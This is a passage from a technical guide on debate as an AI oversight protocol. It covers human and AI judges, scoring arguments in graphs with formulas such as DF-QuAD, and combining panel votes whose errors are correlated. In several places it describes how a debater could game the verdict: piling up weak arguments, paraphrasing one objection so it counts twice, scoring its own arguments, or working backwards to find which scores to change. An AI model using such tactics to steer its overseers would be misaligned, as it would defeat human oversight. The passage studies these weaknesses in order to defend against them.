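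Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts reviewed the questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers and judged that only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

Both groups did slightly worse than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a preliminary experiment with 192 other people, who could chat with an older model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who chatted with it 69%, and people who also read one argument for each answer 73%. Showing people these paired arguments was the closest the researchers came to testing debate, so their results provide little evidence about debates in which each side can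 reply.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight protocol such as debate did better than people advised by a leading AI model that chose its own answer. Doing better than people advised by a consultant who is wrong half the time is much easier. Suppose judges reach 84% accuracy in debates, while the AI system's own first answers are right 90% of the time. Replacing those answers with the judges' verdicts would introduce more errors than it removes, so a designer should always measure the system's unaided accuracy on the same questions.

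The designer can also hide which answer the system originally gave, for example by labelling the two answers A and B and assigning a debater to each. Recchia and colleagues say the judge ideally wouldn't know the system's answer, but they did not test hiding it. The answer can't be hidden when the question is whether a particular AI system is trustworthy, because everyone can guess what the system would say about itself.

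### Missing information and missing skill

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks only information. Once a debater quotes the right sentence, the judge can understand it as well as the debater can. The same was true of the date in the wage debate.

Suppose Bob had instead objected that the report's margins of error were too small, because neighbouring districts tend to have good and bad years together. He could quote the line of code responsible, and software could confirm that he had quoted it accurately. The judge would still not know whether the line was a mistake. She would need someone to explain the statistics, and the only explanations available would come from the two debaters, who each want to win.

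The limited evidence on this gap comes mostly from AI judges. When Khan and colleagues had Claude 2 judge debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions with no hidden text, the debates did not improve Claude 2's accuracy. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 couldn't reason well enough to use the arguments. *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions similarly disappointing results with other weak AI judges, and warns that the positive results with people came from a single domain. People may do better than those models. In the 2026 experiments of Carro and colleagues, debate improved the accuracy of 507 participants who lacked expertise rather than access to a text.

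A designer can test whether her judges lack only information or also skill by giving a few of them all the source material and unlimited time, without a debate. If nearly all of them answer correctly, as readers of the QuALITY stories did, they lacked only information, and the story experiments are a reasonable guide. If many still answer incorrectly, the debate also has to make up for missing skill, and she needs to run a trial with her own kind of question.

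### Signs that something other than the arguments decided

The influence of style on a verdict is easiest to see in the judge's written reasons. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of wrong debate verdicts partly to superficial features of a debater's behaviour, and 8% to rhetoric. A judge who follows the evidence should be able to name the quotation that decided the verdict. Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

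To test whether order affects verdicts, a designer can show the same finished debate to 40 people, half of them with Alice's answer first and half with Bob's. If Alice wins 16 of 20 verdicts when her answer comes first and 7 of 20 when it comes second, the order is affecting the result, since chance would rarely produce such a gap. The effect of prior belief takes longer to detect, because the designer needs people's beliefs from before and after many debates with known answers. It is best to ask about bias only after the verdict, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* did, so that the questions don't prompt people to look for it.

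| What the judge follows | Sign | Remedy that researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style or length | Longer or more polished arguments win with no better evidence | Strict word limits, in Khan and colleagues | An AI judge had favoured longer arguments. People's accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across trials with different limits |
| Order | The verdict changes when the two answers swap places | Random positions for people, and both orders for AI judges, in Khan and colleagues | People showed little bias after reading a debate, and more when they had to guess without one. Random positions only balance the bias out over many verdicts |
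| Prior belief | Judges keep their first answer about equally often whether it is right or wrong | An opposing debater, in Rahman and colleagues | Judges with mainstream views lost fewer correct answers. The benefit for sceptical or confidently wrong judges is unclear |
| Trust in the AI system | Confidence in its answer rises after checking, even when the answer is wrong | Research questions written by the AI, in Recchia and colleagues | No improvement |

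## Letting people set the strength of single arguments

A judge who gives one verdict on a whole debate doesn't have to say how much each argument counted. If she overrated one, the only way to correct this is to judge the debate again. Computational argumentation, a field that represents disputes as graphs, offers an alternative in which AI systems supply the arguments, people rate or contest them one at a time, and a fixed formula computes the verdict. The formula works with degrees of strength, unlike the yes-or-no aggregators in a decomposition.

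### From attacks to strengths

In the simplest argument graph, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, arguments can attack each other but have no strengths. The dispute over one paper in the wage debate fits into four arguments, each attacking the one before it:

1. The paper supports the assumption.
2. Its data come from cities, while the districts in the report are rural.
3. An appendix table covers rural districts.
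4. The table begins only after the scheme had started.

*Modelling Support Relations between Arguments* defines a set of arguments as defending an argument when the set attacks all of that argument's attackers. The most cautious way to settle a dispute is to accept the arguments that nothing attacks, then keep adding those that the accepted ones defend. The result is called the "grounded extension". Here it contains the fourth argument and the second, because the fourth attacks the second's only attacker. The first argument is left out, so the paper doesn't count, which matches the judge's conclusion.

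When two arguments attack each other, the grounded extension contains neither. A less cautious method selects the largest sets of compatible arguments that defend all their members, but here that gives two sets, one for each argument. Two economists with contradictory estimates would produce this stalemate even if one estimate were much better.

Later graphs therefore give each argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1, which is its strength before supporting and attacking arguments are taken into account. In these graphs, links can represent support as well as attack. A formula combines the base scores and links into a final strength for every argument, including the main claim.

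### Votes as base scores

Leite and Martins (2011), in *Social Abstract Argumentation*, proposed letting the users of a social network vote on arguments. Their graphs have attacks but no support. If an argument has v⁺ votes for it and v⁻ against, its base score is

τ = v⁺ / (v⁺ + v⁻ + ε)

where ε is a small positive number that prevents some symmetrical disputes from having infinitely many solutions. With ε = 0.1, 30 votes for and 10 against give a base score of 0.75. The final strength is the base score multiplied by one minus the strength of each attacker, so an attacker with a strength of 0.4 would lower this argument to 0.45.

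A single vote in favour already gives a base score of 0.91, so readers can tell little from the score about how many people voted. The score also leaves out people who read the argument but could not decide. Rossie (2024) criticises an earlier voting framework for having no neutral votes, because the missing information can affect the outcome. A designer can show the number of votes beside each score and let raters answer "I can't judge this".

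A popular argument can also weaken another argument without being relevant to it. *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks* (Eğilmez, Martins and Leite, 2013) describes an invented debate about banning smoking, in which the claim that governments should ban it has 70 votes for and 70 against. Someone attacks the claim with "I like turtles", which has 19 votes for and 1 against. Under the 2011 formula, the claim's strength falls from 0.50 to 0.02, mostly because of this attack. When people can also vote on whether the attack makes sense, 36 of 40 reject it and the claim ends at 0.35, close to the 0.39 it would have without the attack.

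Raters in an AI debate should judge separately whether each argument is true and whether it matters to the claim. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by giving each link between arguments a weight for relevance, in addition to each argument's base score.

Another problem is that the formula can have several valid solutions when attacks form a cycle. *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) describes four arguments arranged in a square, each with one favourable vote and each attacking its two neighbours. The formula then has three valid solutions. One gives all four arguments the same strength, and the other two give one opposite pair a strength of 0.89 and the other pair 0.01. Dividing all base scores by the number of arguments makes the solution unique, but then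 adding 1,000 unrelated arguments can reverse the ranking of two others. A debate can avoid cycles, and therefore this problem, if each new argument may only attack or support an earlier one.

### Correcting a model's scores

A designer can have a language model score every argument and let people correct the scores. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues had a model write one argument for a claim and one against it, then estimate their base scores. A larger version adds a supporter and an attacker for each of these two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.

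The strengths come from a formula called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It starts with the arguments that have no supporters or attackers and works towards the claim. At each argument, it first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of the supporters into one number, and does the same for the attackers:

v = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

If a side has no arguments, its number is 0. Call the result for the supporters s, the result for the attackers a, and the argument's own base score b. The final strength is then

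b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least a, and

b − b(a − s) if a is larger.

Suppose the claim that the wage assumption is reasonable has a base score of 0.5, with one supporting argument at 0.8 and one attacking argument at 0.6. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.2, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is yes. An economist then reads the supporting argument, decides the model had scored it much too high, and lowers its score to 0.4. The attacking argument is now stronger by 0.2, so the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the verdict becomes no.

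She could also leave the score at 0.8 and attack the supporting argument with a new one, such as "this study covers only two years", at a strength of 0.5. The supporting argument's strength then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the claim again ends at 0.4. Adding an argument takes longer than changing a number, but the next reader can see her reason and contest it.

Freedman and colleagues give a similar example in which a model wrongly rejected a claim because it had scored a fallacious attack at 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 corrected the verdict. Small differences between raters can also change the verdict. In the wage example, the answer is yes if a rater gives the supporter 0.7 but no if the rater gives it 0.5. Freedman and colleagues expect human scores for the same argument to vary widely, which is a reason to collect several ratings when a score is close to the point where the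 verdict changes.

Other methods change how people enter their judgement. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) derives base scores from a user's preferences, so the user doesn't have to invent numbers. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from a desired ranking of arguments to base scores that would produce it. This can help a reviewer see which scores deserve her attention, but someone who wants a particular answer could also use it to find out which scores to change. Hiding the current verdict while people rate the arguments would make that harder.

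### Whose opinion is in the scores

The formula lets people trace a verdict to the scores, but the scores themselves may be unexplained. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o judged 500 medical claims, half of them true. It was right 85% of the time when asked directly, and 82% when it gave a confidence score for the claim. Using that confidence as the claim's base score and adding one argument for each side brought accuracy to 83%. Accuracy was 74% when the base score was fixed at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments counted. The arguments therefore added almost nothing to the model's confidence score, which was a single unexplained number in the graph. A designer who wants the verdict to rest on reasons that people can inspect should start the claim at 0.5, even if this lowers accuracy somewhat.

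A successor, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, to give scores that lead DF-QuAD to the right verdict. The method allows any number of arguments on each side and three verdicts. A claim is false up to a strength of one third, true from two thirds, and uncertain in between. Training the scores raised accuracy on 750 claims from 58.5% to 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of the best model that answered without arguments. On 1,746 real-world claims, accuracy with the three verdicts weighted equally rose from 40.6% to 46.0%, compared with 48.5% for the best model without arguments and about 33% for guessing.

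The researchers also checked how well the scores matched a GPT-5-generated ranking of the arguments by quality, and found that the training that improved the verdicts had made the match worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the untrained scores reached 0.88 and the scores behind the 67.7% result only 0.71. Extra training on ranking and consistency raised the agreement to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell back to 58.4%. So a model can learn scores that produce correct verdicts but don't measure what a person would assume they measure. A reviewer who corrects such a score to reflect the argument's quality could make the verdict worse.

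*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal for the review itself. AI agents argue about how to classify data from industrial equipment, and a human reviewer can accept, reject, rewrite or add arguments. The software recalculates the scores after each change and keeps a record of rejected arguments and original wording. The record also shows which agent's arguments people reject most often.

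In the software that accompanies the proposal, the agent that writes an argument also sets its base score. Debaters can't be allowed to do this, because each is rewarded for winning and would give its own arguments the highest score. Akhtar and Freeman suggest having a separate model set the scores. Under their formula, an argument with no supporters or attackers ends with a strength of 0.50 if its base score is 0, and 0.73 if its base score is 1. A reviewer who thinks an argument is worthless therefore has to reject it rather than set its score to 0.

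Corrections can also apply beyond one case. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) build a general graph for each possible decision and reuse it for individual cases. They apply this method to choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. If a doctor corrects an argument in the shared graph, every later patient benefits, but a mistaken correction would also affect them all.

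### Winning by volume

Suppose Bob has one serious objection to a claim, with a strength of 0.9, and Alice has ten weak arguments for it, each with a strength of 0.2. DF-QuAD combines Alice's arguments into a strength of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The claim ends at 0.496, just below the threshold. An eleventh weak argument raises her side to 0.91 and the claim to 0.507, so Alice wins.

The result also depends on the formula. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. QuAD averages the claim's strength with only its supporters and its strength with only its attackers. The quadratic energy formula adds up the strengths on each side. If the supporters' total is larger by d, it uses d²/(1 + d²) in place of DF-QuAD's s − a. If the attackers' total is larger, it does the same in reverse. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a claim with a base score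 of 0.5.

| Formula | One supporter at 0.8, one attacker at 0.6 | Supporter lowered to 0.4 | Ten supporters at 0.2, one attacker at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.496 |
| QuAD | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.498 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.774 |

With thresholds of one third and two thirds, the formulas give the same verdict in the first two cases. In the third, the verdict is uncertain under DF-QuAD and QuAD but true under quadratic energy. A designer should choose the formula before the debate, so that nobody can pick it for its result. Running a second formula as a check takes little extra computation, and a person can look at the cases where the two disagree.

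Researchers compare formulas by formal properties. One is neutrality, which requires that an argument with strength 0 has no effect. QuAD violates it. A claim at 0.5 with one attacker at 0.6 falls to 0.20, but adding a supporter with strength 0 raises it to 0.35, because QuAD starts averaging once both sides have an argument. A debater could therefore gain from an argument that everyone considers worthless. DF-QuAD leaves the claim at 0.20.

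Monotonicity is the important property for contesting a verdict. Adding an argument for the claim, or raising the score of an existing one, must never lower the claim's strength, and doing the same for an argument against the claim must never raise it. Freedman and colleagues proved in 2024 that DF-QuAD has this property. However, a correction can still have no effect. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the attackers' combined strength is 1 regardless of the others, so lowering another attacker from 0.9 to 0.1 changes nothing. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of monotonicity that rules out such cases.

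Monotonicity ensures that an added argument never counts against its own side, whether a person adds it or it is a debater's eleventh weak argument, so it doesn't stop a debater from gaining by adding many weak arguments. The simplest defence is to limit the number of arguments. With three per side, arguments of strength 0.2 combine to at most 0.49. But Alice would then have to present her 66 papers as one argument, which is harder to check. Eğilmez and colleagues also describe a formula in which only the strongest attack counts. This removes the advantage of adding more arguments, but ten independent studies would then count no more than one.

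### Counting the same point twice

A debater can also gain by rephrasing a good argument. In the wage example, the claim stood at 0.6 with a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6. If Bob repeats his objection in different words and it again scores 0.6, DF-QuAD combines the two objections into 0.84, and the claim falls to 0.48, reversing the verdict.

The formula treats the two objections as separate evidence, so someone has to merge them first. Freedman and colleagues suggested clustering similar arguments in 2024, but as a way to estimate scores. Their 2026 training makes a model score paraphrases more consistently, but two copies with identical scores still count twice. A designer can have software flag similar arguments and ask a person whether they make the same point. To test this process, she can insert paraphrases into finished debates and count how many verdicts change.

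Arguments that look different can rely on the same evidence. Three papers may reach their conclusions in different ways but all use the same wage survey. If each has a strength of 0.6, their combined strength is 0.94, even though one fault in the survey would undermine all three. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) calculates an argument's base score from the strengths of its assumptions. With such a method, a person who doubts the survey can lower its score once, which weakens all three papers. If each falls to 0.2, their combined strength is 0.49. The survey still counts three times, but people can now see this dependence and easily correct it.

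Links in the wrong place can cause larger errors. Suppose a claim depends on genuine data, and three studies based on those data support it with a strength of 0.8 each. If "the data are genuine" is a fourth supporter and a person lowers its strength to 0, the other three still combine to 0.99 and the claim stays near 1. Support in DF-QuAD adds up, so a support link can't make one argument necessary for the others. The designer has to enter "the data are fake" as an attack on each study. At a strength of 1, this attack reduces all three studies to 0 and the claim returns to 0.5. Reviewers should therefore be able to change links as well as scores.

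### When to use scores for single arguments

Researchers have yet to show that people reach better verdicts when they set the strength of single arguments. Freedman and colleagues planned evaluations with people in 2024, and their 2026 paper still lists them as future work. Yin and colleagues tested their method on synthetic graphs, and the cases in Akhtar and Freeman are illustrations. The preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that showing people separate arguments is not enough. People who read one argument for each answer had a Brier score of 0.376, worse than the 0.329 of people who did not. This evidence is indirect, because the participants didn't rate the arguments and no formula computed the verdict.

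Scoring single arguments at half a minute each also roughly doubles the time a person needs for a short debate, as does screening every turn. For training debaters, a single verdict takes less time and doesn't give them a known formula to exploit.

The method is more useful when someone may have to explain or correct the decision later. Suppose the ministry extends the training scheme, and a year later a journal retracts one of the supporting papers. An official can set that paper's strength to 0 and see whether the conclusion still holds. If there were only a judge's overall verdict, someone would have to judge the debate again. A person who disagrees with the decision can also point to the score or link she thinks is wrong, and others can check it without reopening the rest of the debate.

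A designer who doubts the formula can still use the graph. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) recommends argument graphs for systems that show people the evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of a single recommendation. The judge can give her own verdict before seeing the computed one. If the two differ, she can look for the argument that caused the difference and correct its score, or add a consideration missing from the graph.

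## Combining the verdicts of several judges

Two judges can reach different verdicts on the same debate. In the wage debate, one rater may decide for Bob because of the dates in the table, while another misreads the dates and decides for Alice. A designer with several judges, human or AI, needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one.

Under majority vote, each judge decides alone and the answer with the most votes wins. Weighted voting gives more weight to judges who are more confident or have been right more often. The judges can also discuss the debate before they answer, and the designer can require them to agree or let each keep her own view.

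### What a majority vote can add

Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With seven judges, the majority is right 71.0% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 judges.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. When judges vote independently, the accuracy of the majority rises towards 100% as the panel grows if each judge is right more than half the time, and falls towards 0% if each is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time on a panel of three and 29.0% of the time on a panel of seven.

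A good average can hide this problem. Suppose half the questions are about cities and half about rural districts, and judges are right on 80% of the city questions and 40% of the rural ones. Their overall accuracy is 60%, but a panel of seven would be right on 96.7% of the city questions and 29.0% of the rural ones. The panel's average would be 62.8%, instead of the 71.0% it would reach if each judge were 60% accurate on every question. A designer should therefore measure accuracy separately for each kind of question before adding judges.

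### How much each vote should count

When some judges are better than others, equal votes waste information. Suppose both answers are equally likely before anyone votes, and a judge is right with probability p whichever answer is true. Her vote for an answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p). If the judges are independent, these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best rule gives each judge the weight

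w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the larger total.

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5, or 0.41. If two judges at 60% vote for Alice and the judge at 90% votes for Bob, Bob wins by 2.20 to 0.81. This is the right result, since the odds for Bob are 9 to 2.25, a probability of 80%. It would take six judges at 60% to outvote the one at 90%. A majority vote of these three judges would be right only 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% if the best judge decided alone. Using accuracy itself as the weight would still make Alice the winner, by 1.2 to 0.9.

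The designer has to estimate p from test questions, and a short test gives a poor estimate. If a judge gets 18 of 20 right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, which puts her weight between 0.8 and 4.4. If she gets all 20 right, the formula gives her infinite weight and nobody can outvote her. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record avoids this and brings her weight down to ln 21, or about 3.0.

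A judge's stated confidence can show that she understood one debate better than another, but it may be a poor guide to the probability that she is right, which the formula needs. Suppose a judge says 95% when she is right only 75% of the time, and two others say 80% and are right 80% of the time. If she disagrees with both, her weight of 2.94 exceeds their combined 2.77, so the panel adopts her answer, which is wrong in 84% of such cases. With her true weight of 1.10, she would be outvoted. Weighting by confidence therefore still requires testing, and a designer should first replace each stated level with the accuracy that judges achieved at that level on test questions.

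### People voting on AI debates

In experiments published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues tried several of these rules on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research into them. No domain expert verified the statements.

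The 507 participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. About half held the false belief, which made the false statement in the pair more attractive. Participants then chose between the two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Some then discussed the question.

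| Condition | Right at first | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, one judge, final question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
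| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion between one person and two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Among single judges, 20.7% moved from a wrong answer to a right one after the debate, and only 4.3% moved the other way. Most of the gain came from people who held the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them were still wrong. In consultancies, accuracy didn't improve, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The comparison between the two conditions is weaker than the separate results suggest, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower. With 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, the difference between their final accuracies could easily be due to chance.

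Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related claim, such as one about a later supersonic accident. These judges were right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

The voting figures come from a reanalysis of individual answers, not from groups that actually voted. Carro and colleagues took 216 participants who had read debates in three of the experiments and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate. Majority voting gave the correct answer in 31 groups before the debate and 45 after it, and weighted voting did so in 33 and 47. The debate therefore added 14 correct groups, or 19.4 percentage points, under either rule. Weighted voting was correct in two more groups than majority voting both before and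 after the debate, which is too few to show that weighting works better.

The gain was larger than for single judges, but this doesn't mean that groups learned more from the debates. When individual accuracy is near 50%, a vote among three independent judges turns each extra point of it into about 1.5 points for the panel. The 216 people gained 13 points individually, which would become about 19.5 points for panels. Comparing the 65.3% for weighted voting with the 57.6% for single judges is also risky, because the groups included people from other experiments. Everyone in the three experiments had done the same thing before any discussion, yet accuracy after the debate ranged from 54.3% to 63.0% across the experiments.

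The voters' prior beliefs mattered much more than the voting rule. After the debate, majority vote was right in 83.3% of groups where at least two of the three voters had started with the true general belief, and in 41.7% of groups where at least two had started with the false one.

More confident people were right more often. In the pooled results from the debate and discussion experiments, people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Accuracy was 74.0% among those whose confidence was at least 75 and 75.0% among those at 85 or more, but this last group gave only 27.6% of the verdicts. People with low confidence before the debate seemed to gain about four points more from it than the others, though the difference was not significant.

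Raw confidence is also hard to use as a weight. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a 40 doesn't mean a 40% chance of being right. Treating it as one in the log-odds formula would give the vote a negative weight and count it for the other side. People at 85 or above were right three times in four, so their votes should get a weight of about ln 3, or 1.10. Treating their ratings as probabilities would give each vote a weight of at least 1.73.

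### When judges discuss the debate

In the discussion experiment, two to four people met in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, but the group did not have to agree. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after, because about as many people abandoned a right answer as a wrong one. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A designer who weights votes by confidence should therefore collect confidence ratings before judges talk to each other.

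In the mixed panels, one person chatted with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told what they were. People's accuracy rose by about four points during the debate and three more during the discussion that followed, but neither change was significant. The models' accuracy fell during the discussion, from 98.8% to 88.4% for the model that started with the true general belief and from 32.6% to 24.4% for the one that started with the false belief.

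This was closer to a second debate with a person taking part than to a jury of three, because each model had instructions to argue for one of the two answers. After the discussion, the two models gave the same answer in only 33.7% of rooms. In the other rooms, the person's vote would have decided the majority. The experiment therefore does not show how well a mixed panel would do if the models voted for whichever answer they judged more convincing.

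Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges. Single models gave mixed results. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some small models mostly followed whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Voting among copies of such a model would not remove this bias, because every copy would share it.

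The researchers gave each panel judge a true or false general belief in its instructions, so that one side always had one more judge than the other. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the varied panels, the judges were drawn from five models and each had a different demographic profile. The first row below counts panel verdicts, and the other rows count individual judges' answers.

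| Panel | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies, agreement required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three varied judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven varied judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Requiring panels to agree significantly lowered accuracy. Part of the reason may be the scoring, which counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed (about 16) as wrong. The net loss was 19 panels. But the requirement also put heavy pressure on judges who were in the minority after the debate. They changed their answer 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree, compared with 25.1% when it didn't.

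In panels of three copies without forced agreement, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the truth had an advantage in open discussion. The pattern reversed in varied panels, and the effect of variety was clear with seven judges, where 11.1% of the correct minority judges gave up their answer and 27.8% of the mistaken ones corrected themselves.

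The gain from discussion was significant only for the seven varied judges. They differed in both model and demographic profile, so it is unclear which difference helped. Their final accuracy of 64.3% was just three points higher than before they read any debate.

Voting without discussion did slightly better than discussion among copies. Three copies reached 53.8% by majority vote and 55.3% by weighted vote. The debate did not significantly improve either result, and seven copies were not reliably better than three. The models' stated confidence was a particularly bad weight because it depended mainly on whether an answer matched the belief in their instructions. As a result, judges given a false belief were less confident when they were right.

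### When judges make the same mistakes

Copies of one model clearly violate Condorcet's condition of independence, and using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other. If the models had been just as accurate individually but made independent mistakes, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

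The usual measure of this loss is the effective number of votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of c, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Here c is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if the judges always go wrong on the same questions. For nine judges with c = 0.391, the formula gives 2.18, so the share of wrong votes varies from question to question as much as it would with about two independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

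A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Weighting votes by accuracy raised the panel's result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more similar.

In the same data, panels of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That suggests people make more varied mistakes than models do. But the "correct" label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake shared by most people would have counted as correct.

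Better models may share more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

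Hossain and colleagues made the votes more independent by adding five weaker open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On that dataset, however, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the others, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. So adding a judge who makes different mistakes helps if the judge's accuracy is close to that of the others, but can hurt if it is much lower.

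Asking the same model repeatedly adds very little accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), one, three and five votes from the small model Qwen3-1.7B were right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. The paper predicts such results with a formula in which the judges' chance of being right varies from question to question. That chance follows a beta distribution with parameters p(1/c − 1) and (1 − p)(1/c − 1), where p is a judge's average accuracy and c is the correlation between whether any two judges are right. For panels made up of copies of one model, the formula's typical error was under one percentage point, compared with eight or nine points for the calculation that assumes independence. The table applies the formula to judges who are right 60% of the time.

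| Error correlation | Three judges | Seven judges | Very many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | 71.0% | Close to 100% |
| 0.2 | 62.6% | 64.5% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 61.2% | 62% |

Seven judges with a correlation of 0.2 do slightly worse than three independent ones. Other measurements of AI juries also show little or no gain from combining judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single model by 0.06 points, and no discussion between models did better than its strongest member alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median score of several AI judges on seven sets of graded answers, and the median did not reliably beat the most accurate judge on any of them.

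These AI juries graded answers or labelled texts, and did not read debates. A debate could reduce the judges' shared mistakes if a debater points them out, or increase them if every judge reads the same misleading argument.

### Choosing a panel

Designers should first check whether judges make their mistakes independently, since neither weights nor extra judges can make up for shared mistakes. They can estimate this by having two judges decide the same 100 test debates. Suppose each judge is wrong on 40. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 16 of the same debates. If both are wrong on 25, the correlation is (0.25 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.38, and a panel of five such judges is worth two independent votes.

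An average can hide a small group of judges who are wrong on the same questions. Hossain and colleagues showed this by changing the answer key so that judges with a strong preference for one position in the list made their errors together. The apparent number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the panel's majority verdicts became less reliable. It is therefore worth checking which judges are wrong on the same questions, and whether they share a prior belief or saw the arguments in the same order. A designer can then recruit people with other views or reverse the order for half the panel. Collecting every vote before judges see each other's answers costs nothing and keeps one confident person from influencing the rest.

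Majority vote is a sensible default voting rule when judges are about equally good. Log-odds weights are worth the trouble when test results show large differences in accuracy, such as 90% for one judge and 60% for another. In either case, the designer should compare the panel with its best member on questions she did not use to set the weights. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to choose between majority vote and more elaborate rules. The method selected majority vote on all eight fact-checking datasets to which they applied it.

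Votes on the same debate also aren't independent evidence when comparing two protocols. Ten judges who read the same 100 debates produce 1,000 votes, but the sample is still only 100 debates. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of comparisons where the correct analysis found none.

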